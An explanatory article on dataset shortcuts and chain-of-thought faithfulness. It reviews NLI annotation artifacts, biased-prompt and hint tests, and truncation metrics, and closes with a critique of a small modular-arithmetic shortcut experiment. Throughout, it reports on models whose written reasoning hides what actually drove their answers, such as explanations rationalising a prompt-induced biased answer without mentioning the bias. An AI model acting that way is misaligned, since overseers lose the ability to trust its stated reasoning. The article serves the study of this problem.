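# Dataset shortcuts and unfaithful chain-of-thought reasoning

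## What does it mean for an answer to be guessable without its reasoning?

A chain of thought is the reasoning steps that a language model writes before its final answer. If a user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres, the model will typically write that the third side is 13 by Pythagoras' theorem, then add the three lengths and answer 30. Writing steps like these often raises accuracy on mathematics and logic problems. People can also check the steps, and many take them as a record of how the model reached its answer.

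A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. When the model produces the answer, it has both the question and the written steps to work from. In stepwise reasoning it computes the answer from the written steps alone, while in skip-step reasoning it computes the answer from the question and ignores the steps. The text can look exactly the same either way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case that Lindsey and colleagues found by tracing the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. Part of the work was ordinary addition, and part resembled a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits.

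Faithfulness is the degree to which the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues break it into four conditions. Changing a step should change the answer (causal relevance). The answer should depend on the steps and have no hidden cause (causal dependence). The steps should include every critical cause (completeness), and they should be good reasoning by ordinary standards (soundness). Barez and colleagues hold soundness loosely, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. A chain does not have to mirror every internal operation. Nobody can observe a large model's internal reasoning path directly, a practical problem central to *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy.

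### The guessing baseline

A dataset shortcut is a regularity in the data that predicts the answer without the intended reasoning. Suppose a dataset has 100 word problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 19, and 70 of the answers are 5. Always answering 5 gets 70% right without looking at the question. This 70% is the guessing baseline, the accuracy of a simple rule that uses only the shortcut.

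Now suppose that 20 of the other 30 problems contain the word "refund" and have the answer 0, and that no other problem contains the word. The rule "0 if there is a refund, otherwise 5" gets 90%. In general, a rule that uses one feature s of the question does best by giving the most common answer for each value of s. Its accuracy is then the sum over s of P(s) × max P(answer | s), which here is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 70/80 = 0.9. The baseline rose from 70% to 90% because someone thought to look for the word "refund", so any published guessing baseline is a lower bound that a better rule might exceed.

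Suppose two models both score 85% on this set, and both write tidy steps. The first works the problems out but makes mistakes on 15 of them. The second can work out only half of the problems and answers 5 for the rest, so it gets all 70 problems whose answer is 5 and 15 of the other 30. A full test set, with items drawn like the training data, cannot distinguish the two models. A shortcut test set contains only items with the shortcut (here, the problems whose answer is 5), and the second model scores 100% on it. A clean test set removes the shortcut, in this case by making every answer from 0 to 19 equally common and dropping the telltale word. On that set, the first model still scores near 85%, while the second falls to about 52%.

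Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is that the answers are guessable, which is a fact about the data that the always-5 rule establishes without any language model. The second is that a particular model guesses. This doesn't follow from the first, because a model that reasons perfectly scores 100% on a guessable set without guessing. The third is that the written steps conceal the guess. This doesn't follow from the second, because a model that writes "most of these come to 5, so 5" has guessed, but its chain is faithful.

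### Four ways in which data give answers away

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a system labels the relationship between two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The usual labels are entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction and neutral. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) collected ten such datasets, and its results illustrate most of the ways an answer can be guessable without its reasoning.

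The clearest case of a guessable answer is one that appears often in the dataset. In Add-one RTE, a dataset about adjectives and nouns, one label covers 85.3% of the test items, so a system that always gives that label is 85.3% accurate. In SICK, the most common of three labels covers 56.9%.

Structural features of the question, such as its length, its wording or the presence of a "not", also make the answer guessable, but they are harder to notice. Poliak and colleagues give the example of the Story Cloze task, in which a system reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. Schwartz and colleagues achieved the best results of the time with a linear classifier that used only the writing style of the endings, without the story.

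When a question has few possible answers, a model can often guess correctly even if the data are perfectly balanced. In DPR, a two-label dataset about what pronouns refer to, always choosing the most common label is correct 49.95% of the time without any reasoning, and no better rule was found. Having few options can also lead a model to the right answer despite a small arithmetic error. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, noticed that when a model's steps led to a number that was not among the choices, the model often picked the closest one.

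The last way to guess an answer is from a leaked hint or identifier, such as an answer key left in a file's metadata, a correct option that is always in the same position, or a record number that correlates with the label. Repeated text can also act as an identifier. In SciTail, a dataset made from school science questions, the same hypothesis can appear with several premises, and where those copies share a label, a system can memorise the hypothesis and its label.

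Counting the labels shows whether one answer is frequent, and the question format shows whether there are few possible answers. Structural features and leaks are harder to detect, because someone has to suspect them first or train a classifier to find them.

### Datasets that a classifier could solve from half the input

To build the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) and its successor MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one per label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, the classifier could not have been doing inference, yet it labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly. Always choosing the most common label would get 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets, the classifier reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared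 with about 35% for the most common label.

These patterns seem to have arisen because workers wrote quickly. To contradict a caption, they used "nobody", "no" or "never", or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Cats appear in contradictions because so many of the original photographs showed dogs. For entailments, workers replaced "dog" with "animal" and "beach" with "outdoors". For neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose or a reason, which made the sentences longer. About half of all SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their sample premise had two dogs running through a field and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors". No single giveaway word is very frequent, so someone testing one-word rules by hand would have missed most of the effect.

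Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural classifier. On six, it did better than always guessing the most common label, and on the other four it gave the most common label every time. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. The result on SPR is odder. Researchers generated that dataset automatically from existing linguistic annotations, so no crowd workers wrote its hypotheses, yet the classifier scored 86.6% without the premise. The best published system, which had the premise, scored 80.6%.

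This evidence shows that the answers can be guessed. To find out whether full NLI systems did guess, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and items that it got wrong ("hard"), and ran three leading systems on both. The best system scored 93.4% on easy SNLI items and 72.7% on hard ones; on MultiNLI's matched test set, the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that the systems relied heavily on the artifacts. That is probably right, though the hard items may also be harder for other reasons. A system that used only the classifier's cues would have failed on nearly every hard item, so these systems were getting some information from the premise.

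Deleting the easy items does not fix such a dataset. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it then predicts those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues thought it better to balance the artifacts across labels than to remove them.

A model that scores close to the guessing baseline may be guessing, or it may only be failing a hard test. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a benchmark, built in rounds to defeat the models of the time, on which hypothesis-only classifiers do poorly. In the second and third rounds, though, a full model called RoBERTa was hardly better than its hypothesis-only version. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the test rather than to guessing, because the same training data brought RoBERTa to about 86% on MultiNLI.

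*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same problem in NLI datasets whose hypotheses were written by language models, where a classifier again did well without seeing the premise. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on the human-written ones in SNLI, which suggests that language models share patterns that differ from those of human writers.

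### A shortcut in the prompt

None of those classifiers wrote any reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) studied the question in models that write out a chain of thought. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 on 13 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection on which models at the time did much worse than the average human rater. Each prompt contained 7 to 15 worked examples with reasoning, followed by a new question. In the biased version, the researchers reordered the options in the examples so that the correct one was always (A). They focused their analysis on new questions where (A) was wrong.

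Accuracy fell by 18.7 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and by 4.7 for Claude 1.0, nearly all because the models switched from correct answers to the ones the bias favoured. Their explanations changed too. One question asked whether it is plausible that Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". With ordinary examples, Claude wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, and answered "plausible". With the always-(A) examples, it wrote that the phrase is uncommon in soccer and probably refers to American football or golf, and answered "(A) implausible". Across the kinds of bias tested, the researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers and found only one that mentioned the bias.

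The larger fall of 36 points in the same paper comes from a different test, in which the user's message suggested an answer ("I think the answer is A") and the prompt for GPT-3.5 contained no worked examples. The figure is often wrongly attributed to the reordering of options, including by Barez and colleagues.

Two details qualify this result. None of the worked examples mentioned the position of the answer, so a model that imitated their style would not have mentioned it either. Reasoning also weakened the pattern's influence, even though the models never mentioned the pattern in their chains of thought. With the always-(A) prompt, Claude 1.0 scored 63.2% when it answered straight away and 80.1% when it reasoned first, while GPT-3.5 went from 55.2% to 58.7%.

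The shortcut in this experiment was in the prompt; nobody had trained either model on data in which (A) was always correct. The researchers could therefore remove the pattern and run the same model on the same question, which isolates the pattern's effect unusually well. A shortcut in the training data ends up in the model's weights, so the obvious way to get an unbiased model for comparison is to train a second one. Turpin and colleagues showed that a model can follow a regularity without revealing it in its chain of thought, but their experiment does not show whether training on guessable data teaches a model to do this.

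### Testing whether the steps matter

Comparing answers with and without a bias works only if researchers already know the bias. More general tests of faithfulness fall into three groups. The first checks whether the steps and the answer agree, the second alters or truncates the steps, and the third adds a hint to see whether the chain of thought mentions it.

Checking agreement is the easiest method because it requires only the text. Barez and colleagues give an example of what it can catch. A model calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, when it should be 13, and a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides. The 13 came from some computation outside the written steps. The reasoning inconsistency ratio (RIR1), the share of chains with a wrong step that still end in a correct answer, is a measure of this kind.

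Shen and colleagues had two experts read more than 1,000 chains from four models and judge whether each one was faithful. Of 790 chains with a correct answer, the experts called 185 unfaithful, or 23%. The experts agreed closely with each other, but they could not see the model's computation. They relied on visible signs, most often a skipped step, and a model may skip a step because it guessed or because the step was too obvious to write. Readers can also miss a shortcut when the chain is coherent and correct but played no part in the answer.

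Detecting that case requires altering the chain. Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks, sampling 100 chains per question. In one test, they cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. In another, they had a second model insert a mistake into one sentence, let the assistant continue from there, and asked for the answer again. If the answer stays the same however the chain is altered, the model was probably not using it. The non-flip rate (INR) rests on the same reasoning. It is the share of cases in which the answer stays the same after a random replacement of the written step.

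The score for each test is the area above a curve that shows how often the cut-off chain gives the same answer as the complete one, plotted against how much of the chain remains. A score of 0 means that cutting the chain never changes the answer. The table gives four of the eight tasks, with accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Score, chain cut off | Score, mistake added |
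|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The full chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy and two other science sets. On LogiQA, the reasoning steps raised accuracy by about one point, yet answers depended on them more than on any other task except AQuA. Replacing the chain with a row of dots did not improve accuracy over having no chain, so the extra computing time alone was not helping. Rewording the chain made little difference, so the phrasing probably did not carry hidden information.

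On ARC Easy, the model got 96% with no reasoning steps. Most of the questions have four options, so blind guessing would get about 25%. The model knew the answers or could work them out internally, so it didn't need the chain. If an answer stays the same when the steps are removed, that is evidence of skip-step reasoning, not of a shortcut in the data. On a guessable dataset, these tests cannot distinguish a model that knows the answer from one that guesses it.

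Skip-step reasoning is not necessarily unfaithful. Lanham and colleagues say that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer may still correctly describe how the model reached it. When editing the chain does change the answer, the result is also ambiguous. Barez and colleagues warn that an edited chain may look so unlike anything the model would write that the disruption itself changes the answer.

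### Hint tests and the dispute over them

The third family turns Turpin's idea into a routine test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran it on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought and have weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 exam-style questions without a hint, then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. Some hints were social, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. Others leaked an answer, for example through an "answer key" tag in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted option, a judge model decided whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

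The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. For the metadata leak, the rate was 69.9%. These rates depend heavily on the classifier. A second classifier, which began with a keyword search, put the overall rate at 82.6% on the same chains, and for the professor hint the two classifiers gave 53.9% and 97.3%. Young got 74.8% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for which Chen and colleagues had reported 39% in 2025. He attributes the difference partly to his more explicit hints, and partly to a possible update of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

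Much of that disagreement is about what counts as acknowledging a cue. A chain can mention a professor and then argue for the professor's answer on other grounds. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, therefore require the chain to state the decision to act on the cue, not just mention it. Their cues are user preferences (such as liberal or conservative) rather than exam answers. They present each preference either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer it, and place it either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. The verbalised commitment rate (VCR) is the share of cue-following answers whose chain states the decision. The rate of silent adoption is the share of all answers that follow the cue, multiplied by (1 − VCR).

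All 15 models stated the decision in their chains less often when they had to infer the preference than when it was announced, and less often when it came through a tool than in a user message. The gap between user message and tool ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 across models. A dataset shortcut is closer to an inferred cue than to an announced one, since nobody labels it as a hint, so this result is more relevant here than the high rates for blunt hints. However, each preference has only two sides, so some answers that match the cue would have matched it anyway, and there was no decision for their chains to report. Gema and colleagues keep only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

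In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to calling a chain unfaithful because it leaves out the hint. They argue that a few sentences can't describe everything a large network computes, so a chain that omits the hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. On three small models, the usual hint test labeled at least 80% of chains unfaithful. Among other tests, they replaced these chains with dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so those chains had some influence on the answer.

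They also sampled many chains per question and measured how often at least one of k samples mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% at 16 samples, which suggests that a single chain that omits the hint is weak evidence about what the model can report. The other two small models stayed below 50%.

Their most direct argument splits the hint's effect into a direct and an indirect part. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer given a question and a chain of thought. Let x be the plain question, x′ the question with the hint, c the chain written for x, and c′ the chain written for x′ that never names the hint. The direct effect is the average change from adding the hint while keeping the old chain, p(x′, c) − p(x, c). The indirect effect is the average change from using the chain the hint produced while leaving the hint out, p(x, c′) − p(x, c). For the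 professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero on every small model and task. The chain carried part of the hint's influence without naming it, so it was not just an explanation added after the answer was settled.

This evidence also has weaknesses. The judge that decided whether a chain named the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31% against the authors' own labels, although the dots test and a related test gave the same overall result when restricted to chains with no hint words. The larger question is what a reader wants from the chain. Barez and colleagues grant that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. They also count completeness as part of faithfulness, at least for critical causes, and a hint that flips the answer is surely a critical cause. A chain that discusses chemistry while passing on the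 influence of an answer key misleads its reader, even though it plays a causal role in producing the answer.

The objection is weakest for dataset shortcuts. Zaman and Srivastava tested two hints that resemble shortcuts: an answer in the metadata, and black squares that marked the correct option in the worked examples and the suggested option in the question. Extra samples hardly helped the small models with either hint, though a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, improved somewhat. Most of the metadata hint's effect bypassed the chain of thought, while more of the black squares' effect went through it, even though the chain didn't mention the squares.

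Hint tests can also miss shortcuts learned from training data. They count only cases in which a planted hint changes the model's answer, in most of these studies to a wrong one, because the hint's influence isn't visible otherwise. A shortcut in training data usually leads to the correct answer, so when the model relies on one, there is no changed answer for the test to score.

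## What happens when a small model learns arithmetic from data with shortcuts?

Nobody can list every regularity in the training data of a large language model. A small model trained only on computer-generated sums is easier to study, because the researchers know exactly which questions can be answered with a shortcut. In February 2026, Wang, Alazali and Zhong used such a model to test whether these questions lead it to ignore the reasoning steps it writes.

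The sums use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, where seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock. In arithmetic modulo 38, every result is the remainder after division by 38, a whole number from 0 to 37. For instance, 5 × 9 is 45, which leaves 7. Negative results wrap around too, so 7 − 12, which is −5, becomes 33 when 38 is added. This keeps the vocabulary small, because the model needs only 38 numbers, and it makes every answer a single token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes.

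### The task and the model

Each training example has a question, one written step and an answer:

(a − b) × c → d × c → o

The sign in the brackets is equally likely to be plus or minus. If a is 7, b is 12, c is 5 and the sign is minus, the chain is (7 − 12) × 5 → 33 × 5 → 13. The arithmetic is modulo 38, so −5 becomes 33 and 165 becomes 13. A model that reasons stepwise works out the brackets first, then gets 13 by multiplying the 33 and the 5 it has just written, while a skip-step model gets 13 directly from the 7, the 12 and the 5 in the question.

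On error-free data, both routes always give the right answer. In *emergent reasoning*, his own account of the work, Zhong (2026) points out that nobody can therefore tell from a consistent chain which route the model took.

The researchers also added errors to the training data. After generating a correct chain, their program replaced numbers with random ones, with probability 0.01 in the question and 0.1 in the step, and left the answer unchanged. A training chain might read (7 − 12) × 5 → 20 × 9 → 13, where the answer fits the question but not the step. With this noise, the question leads to the given answer about 99% of the time and the step about 90%, so the model can predict the answer more accurately by skipping the step, even where there is no shortcut.

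The model is a tiny transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. It has three layers and, going by its published dimensions, about 600,000 weights. Training one took about 50 minutes on a single graphics card. The model learned to predict the written step and the answer, but not the question. It started from random weights and saw no other text, so anything it learned about multiplying by 0 came from these chains.

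The researchers used two test sets of 1,000 questions each, a full set and a shortcut set. For the shortcut set, they picked only questions in which c is 0, 2 or 19 from another batch.

### Three measures, worked by hand

Let qᵢ be the i-th of n test questions, sᵢ the step the model wrote for it, and rᵢ a random replacement for that step. Let p(y | q, s) be the probability the model gives to answer y after question q and step s.

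The non-flip rate counts how often the model's most probable answer survives the replacement:

INR = (1/n) × the number of questions for which the most probable y under p(y | qᵢ, sᵢ) is also the most probable y under p(y | qᵢ, rᵢ)

Suppose the step 33 × 5 in the chain (7 − 12) × 5 → 33 × 5 → 13 is replaced with 20 × 9. A stepwise model then gets 180, which is 28 modulo 38, and answers 28. A skip-step model still answers 13. Only the unchanged answer counts toward the INR, so if 300 of 1,000 answers stay the same, the INR is 0.30.

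The INR looks only at the top answer. Interventional distribution sensitivity (IDS) looks at all the probabilities and measures how far they move when the step changes:

IDS = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σ_y p(y | qᵢ, sᵢ) × log [ p(y | qᵢ, sᵢ) / p(y | qᵢ, rᵢ) ]

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose that after the original step, 33 × 5, the model gives 13 a probability of 0.9 and 28 a probability of 0.1, and that the two probabilities swap when the step is replaced with 20 × 9. With natural logarithms, this chain contributes 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If the replacement only moved the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the contribution would be about 0.04. The top answer would still be 13, so the INR would count the step as having no effect, but the IDS would still reflect a slight one.

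A higher IDS therefore means more dependence on the step, whereas a higher INR means less. The IDS has no upper limit. On noise-free data in the researchers' original version of the task, it averaged 24.7 while the INR was 0. A few chains with extreme changes can dominate the average, which makes the size of a difference in average IDS hard to interpret.

The reasoning inconsistency ratio requires no replacement. It compares the model's own chains with the correct ones:

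RIR1 = (chains with a wrong step and a correct answer) / (chains with a wrong step)

Suppose the model answers the same question with (7 − 12) × 5 → 31 × 5 → 13. The bracket should be 33, and 31 × 5 leaves a remainder of 3, but the model still gives the correct answer, 13. The chain therefore counts in both the numerator and the denominator of RIR1. If the model had answered 3, the answer would follow from the wrong step, and the chain would count only in the denominator. If 40 of 1,000 chains contain a wrong step and 10 of those 40 still end in the correct answer, RIR1 is 0.25. The other 960 chains don't affect it. As the model gets better at writing steps, the ratio is calculated from fewer chains.

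### How often is the answer 0?

The original version of the task uses chains of the form a × b − c → d − c → e, with modulus 97. For someone who sees only c, the best rule is to answer as if a × b were 0, which is right only about 2.1% of the time. Putting the multiplication last makes c much more informative, because multiplying d by some numbers removes most of the differences between its possible values, and multiplying by 0 removes all of them.

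The choice of 38 as the modulus adds a second case. Because 38 is 2 × 19, any even number times 19 is 0 modulo 38, so when c is 19, half of all values of d give 0. With a prime modulus such as 97, a product is 0 only if one of the factors is 0.

The table shows how many of the 38 equally likely values of d lead to the answer 0.

| Value of c | How many such values | Values of d that give 0 | Chance that the answer is 0 |
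|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38 | 100% |
| 19 | 1 | 19 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5.3% |
| Other even numbers | 17 | 2 | 5.3% |
| Other odd numbers | 18 | 1 | 2.6% |

Wang, Alazali and Zhong do not report these percentages or the guessing baselines below. Both follow from the definition of the task, assuming every value of c is equally common, as in the original version.

Always answering 0 is right for 111 of the 38 × 38 = 1,444 combinations of c and d, or 7.7% of the full test set. No rule that uses c alone can do better. For example, when c is 2, the answer is equally likely to be any of the 19 even numbers, so 0 is as good a guess as any other. On the shortcut test set, if its three values of c are equally common, always answering 0 is right (1 + 1/2 + 2/38) / 3 of the time, or about 52%. On a clean test set without those three values, it would be right 3.9% of the time.

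The researchers write that there is "a high probability" of a 0 answer for all three values of c. This is true for 0 and fair for 19, but wrong for 2, where the chance is 1 in 19. A value of 2 predicts a 0 answer no better than 4 or 36 does, so about a third of the shortcut test set has no shortcut of the kind they describe. If guessing on the other two values causes the effect they were looking for, an average over all three understates it. The simplest way to find out would have been to break the results down by c, which they do not do.

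With 19, the answer is 0 if d is even and 19 if d is odd, and d is even whenever a and b are both even or both odd. A model could therefore learn a rule that also uses a and b, and answer every such question correctly without working out the bracket. Adding this rule raises the baseline on the shortcut test set from 52% to 68%.

It is debatable whether these cases belong with the shortcuts that worry people elsewhere. The researchers compare them to a prompt that mentions a famous professor's opinion, and describe shortcut features in general as spuriously correlated with the answer. But the professor can be wrong, whereas anything times 0 is 0, so a pupil who sees (7 − 12) × 0 and writes 0 at once has understood the question and made no mistake. The experiment can test faithfulness by showing that the written step did not affect the answer on such questions, but it cannot show that the model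 would follow a regularity that sometimes leads to a wrong answer.

The shortcut is also rare. It covers 3 of the 38 values of c, or about 79 questions in a full test set of 1,000, and always answering 0 fails on more than 90% of questions. In a dataset dominated by one label, such as Add-one RTE, a model could do well by guessing alone. Here, a model with high accuracy must have learned to calculate, and it can be guessing on only a small share of the questions.

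### The two test sets compared

With noise of 0.01 in the questions and 0.1 in the steps, the RIR1 was higher on the shortcut test set (where c was 0, 2 or 19) than on the full one throughout training, meaning that the model more often reached the correct answer after writing a wrong step. The IDS was lower on the shortcut set throughout, so replacing the step changed the answer probabilities less. Both results suggest that the model depended less on its written step when a shortcut might be available. The researchers conclude that shortcuts increase skip-step reasoning. They plot the results over training and describe the direction of each gap, but do not state its size.

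In the main text, they write that the INR is "consistently lower on the shortcut test set" and take this as a sign of more skip-step reasoning. But by their own definition, a lower INR means that more answers flipped when the step changed, which is a sign of less skip-step reasoning. Zhong's account of the metric matches this definition.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers wrote "lower" when they meant "higher". In the caption of the same figure, they describe the INR as a measure of unfaithfulness that becomes large early, and in the appendix they describe the RIR1 result as consistent with that figure. "Lower" would also be the right word for the IDS, which they report alongside the INR. They make a similar mistake in the appendix, where they write that the RIR1 fell from 1 to 0 when they swapped the order of the question and the step, although their table shows it rising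 from 0 to 1. Anyone who cites the sentence about the INR as written is citing evidence against the paper's conclusion.

The timing is less clear than the direction. According to the caption, the INR grows large early in training, but according to the appendix, it rises only once, near the end. Both could be true if the caption describes the shortcut set and the appendix describes the full one, but neither makes that distinction. The RIR1 rose in stages. The researchers attribute this to the model's improving accuracy on the written step, which affects the RIR1 but not the INR. Their explanation is plausible, because a chain drops out of the ratio once the model gets its step right. The RIR1 therefore covers different sets of questions early and late in training, and it can rise because the remaining questions have changed as well as because the model reasons differently.

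The appendix also contains runs with modulus 94, where the shortcut values of c are 0, 2 and 47, and with heavier step noise of 0.3 or 0.5. The question noise stays at 0.01. Wang, Alazali and Zhong plot all three measures for these runs but do not discuss the results, so their written claims rest on the runs with step noise of 0.1. The appendix describes the modulus-38 run as a repeat with the modulus "reduced from 94 to 38", but the main text gives 38 as the setting from the start. This leaves some doubt about which modulus produced the main curves.

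The difference hardly affects the guessing baseline on the shortcut test set, which is 51% for modulus 94, but it changes how often shortcuts appear in training. The three values make up 7.9% of questions with modulus 38 and 3.2% with modulus 94. Always answering 0 on the full test set is correct 7.7% of the time with modulus 38 and 3.2% with modulus 94.

The researchers tested one model on two sets of questions. Even if they are right about the direction of every curve, the gap can show only that the model behaves differently on questions with a shortcut, which is a narrower claim than "shortcuts make models less faithful". To find out whether training on those questions also teaches the model to neglect its steps on all the others, someone would have to train a second model on the same task with c never equal to 0 or 19, then compare the two models on a clean test set.

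The full test set is also an imperfect comparison because about 8% of its questions contain the shortcut, which makes the reported gap about 8% smaller than the gap between the shortcut set and a clean one. More seriously, even a model that always computes its answer from the written step would not score exactly 0 on the INR or the RIR1, and its scores could differ between the two sets.

In every shortcut run, the steps were at least ten times as noisy as the questions, which by itself favors working from the question. No run combined a shortcut with error-free data, so the experiment cannot show whether a shortcut causes skip-step reasoning by itself or only adds to the effect of the noise. The researchers also do not mention repeating the shortcut runs with other random seeds, although in the original task, changing only the seed changed when the model switched from one way of reasoning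 to another, and sometimes which one it ended with.

### A task with nothing to guess and no way to skip

The model doesn't need the written step in this arithmetic task, because even a three-layer network can carry out two operations in a single pass. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied small transformers on problems chosen to be provably impossible to solve in a single pass once the input is long enough, and to have a guessing baseline that is known in advance.

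The researchers' questions are products of elements of a finite group. Each question is like a list of instructions for reordering five objects, where the answer is the final ordering. The order of the instructions matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough to find the answer. The researchers draw every element at random with equal probability, which makes all answers equally likely, so the guessing baseline is 1 divided by the number of elements in the group. For A₅, a group of 60 reorderings, the baseline is 1.7%, and no feature of a single instruction improves on it.

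The argument that a model cannot skip the steps rests on the network's fixed depth. A transformer with four layers performs four rounds of computation before it produces a token, however long the question is. If it writes the running product after each instruction, each written token can feed another four rounds, so the total grows with the length of the question. He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any computation with a fixed number of rounds can reach. For long products in A₅, the ceiling equals the guessing baseline. They prove that replacing the chain with text that does not depend on its content, such as filler or a copy of the question, limits any transformer's accuracy to the ceiling or below, regardless of training.

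Their experiments are consistent with this. Transformers that learned to write the running product solved questions of every length tested, from 8 to 128 elements. When the researchers erased the chain, accuracy fell to the guessing baseline, with or without reinforcement learning. Models that learned to answer without a chain did well on short questions, but their accuracy collapsed as the questions grew longer. In models with more layers, the collapse came at longer question lengths.

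Accuracy also fell to the baseline for easier groups, although the theorem does not require so large a drop there, since a single pass can in principle beat guessing. Either those models had never learned to answer without the chain, or they had learned to but the erased chain was too unfamiliar for them to do so.

The shortcut experiment tests whether a model uses its written steps when it could also reach the answer without them. The group problems remove that second option, but only if they involve enough operations. How hard the answer is to guess doesn't determine whether the model needs written steps. A product of three elements of A₅ would be just as hard to guess as a product of 128, yet a small transformer could compute it without writing anything down. Correct answers to such problems therefore rule out guessing, but they don't show that the model used its written steps.

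## How much of the measured gap comes from the metric?

The non-flip rate (INR) rests on the assumption that if a model computes its answer from the written step, changing the step should change the answer. This assumption fails on a question like (7 − 12) × 0. The correct step is 33 × 0, and a model that multiplies the two numbers gets 0. If the 33 becomes a 20, the model multiplies again and still gets 0. Under the INR, the unchanged answer counts as a sign of skip-step reasoning, although the model used the step both times.

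In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) picked their shortcut questions for values of c that help to predict the answer. Those values also make the answer less sensitive to the step. Even a model that never skips a step would therefore show some gap between their shortcut and full test sets, but they do not calculate how large it would be. The baselines and the correction below follow from their definitions of the task and the metrics, but do not come from the paper.

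### What a perfectly stepwise model would score

The random replacement changes d, the first number in the step, but not c, the second, so 33 × 5 can become 20 × 5 but not 20 × 9. The new number d′ is equally likely to be any of the 38 possible values, including d. A stepwise model answers d × c before the replacement and d′ × c after. The answer stays the same exactly when (d′ − d) × c is 0 modulo 38.

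For a given c, gcd(c, 38) values of d′ satisfy this condition, where gcd(c, 38) is the largest whole number that divides both c and 38. When c is 0, gcd(c, 38) is 38. The expected INR of a perfectly stepwise model is therefore the average of gcd(c, 38)/38 over the test questions.

When c = 19, the step 33 × 19 gives 19, and so does 21 × 19, while 20 × 19 gives 0. Replacing 33 with any odd number doesn't change the answer, so half of all replacements have no effect on it.

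RIR1 has the same problem, because a stepwise model that writes a wrong d′ still gets the correct answer if d′ × c equals d × c. If all 37 wrong values are equally likely, the chance of this is (gcd(c, 38) − 1)/37.

| Value of c | How many such values | INR of a stepwise model | RIR1 of a stepwise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 19 | 1 | 50% | 48.6% |
| Even, except 0 | 18 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
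| Odd, except 19 | 18 | 2.6% | 0% |
| Full test set | 38 | 7.7% | 5.2% |
| Shortcut test set (0, 2 and 19) | 3 | 51.8% | 50.5% |

The INR column matches the guessing baselines for always answering 0, because both calculations count the numbers that give 0 when multiplied by c.

The assumption about wrong steps is fairly safe late in training. Wang, Alazali and Zhong sample the chains for RIR1 at temperature 1, so the model writes each number with the probability it assigns to that number. About 10% of the training steps contain a random number, so a model that has learned the data well will write random numbers at about the same rate. The assumption could fail earlier in training. If a model learned whether d is odd or even before it learned the exact value, all its wrong steps would still lead to the correct answer when c is 19, and the RIR1 baseline on the shortcut set would rise to about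 67%.

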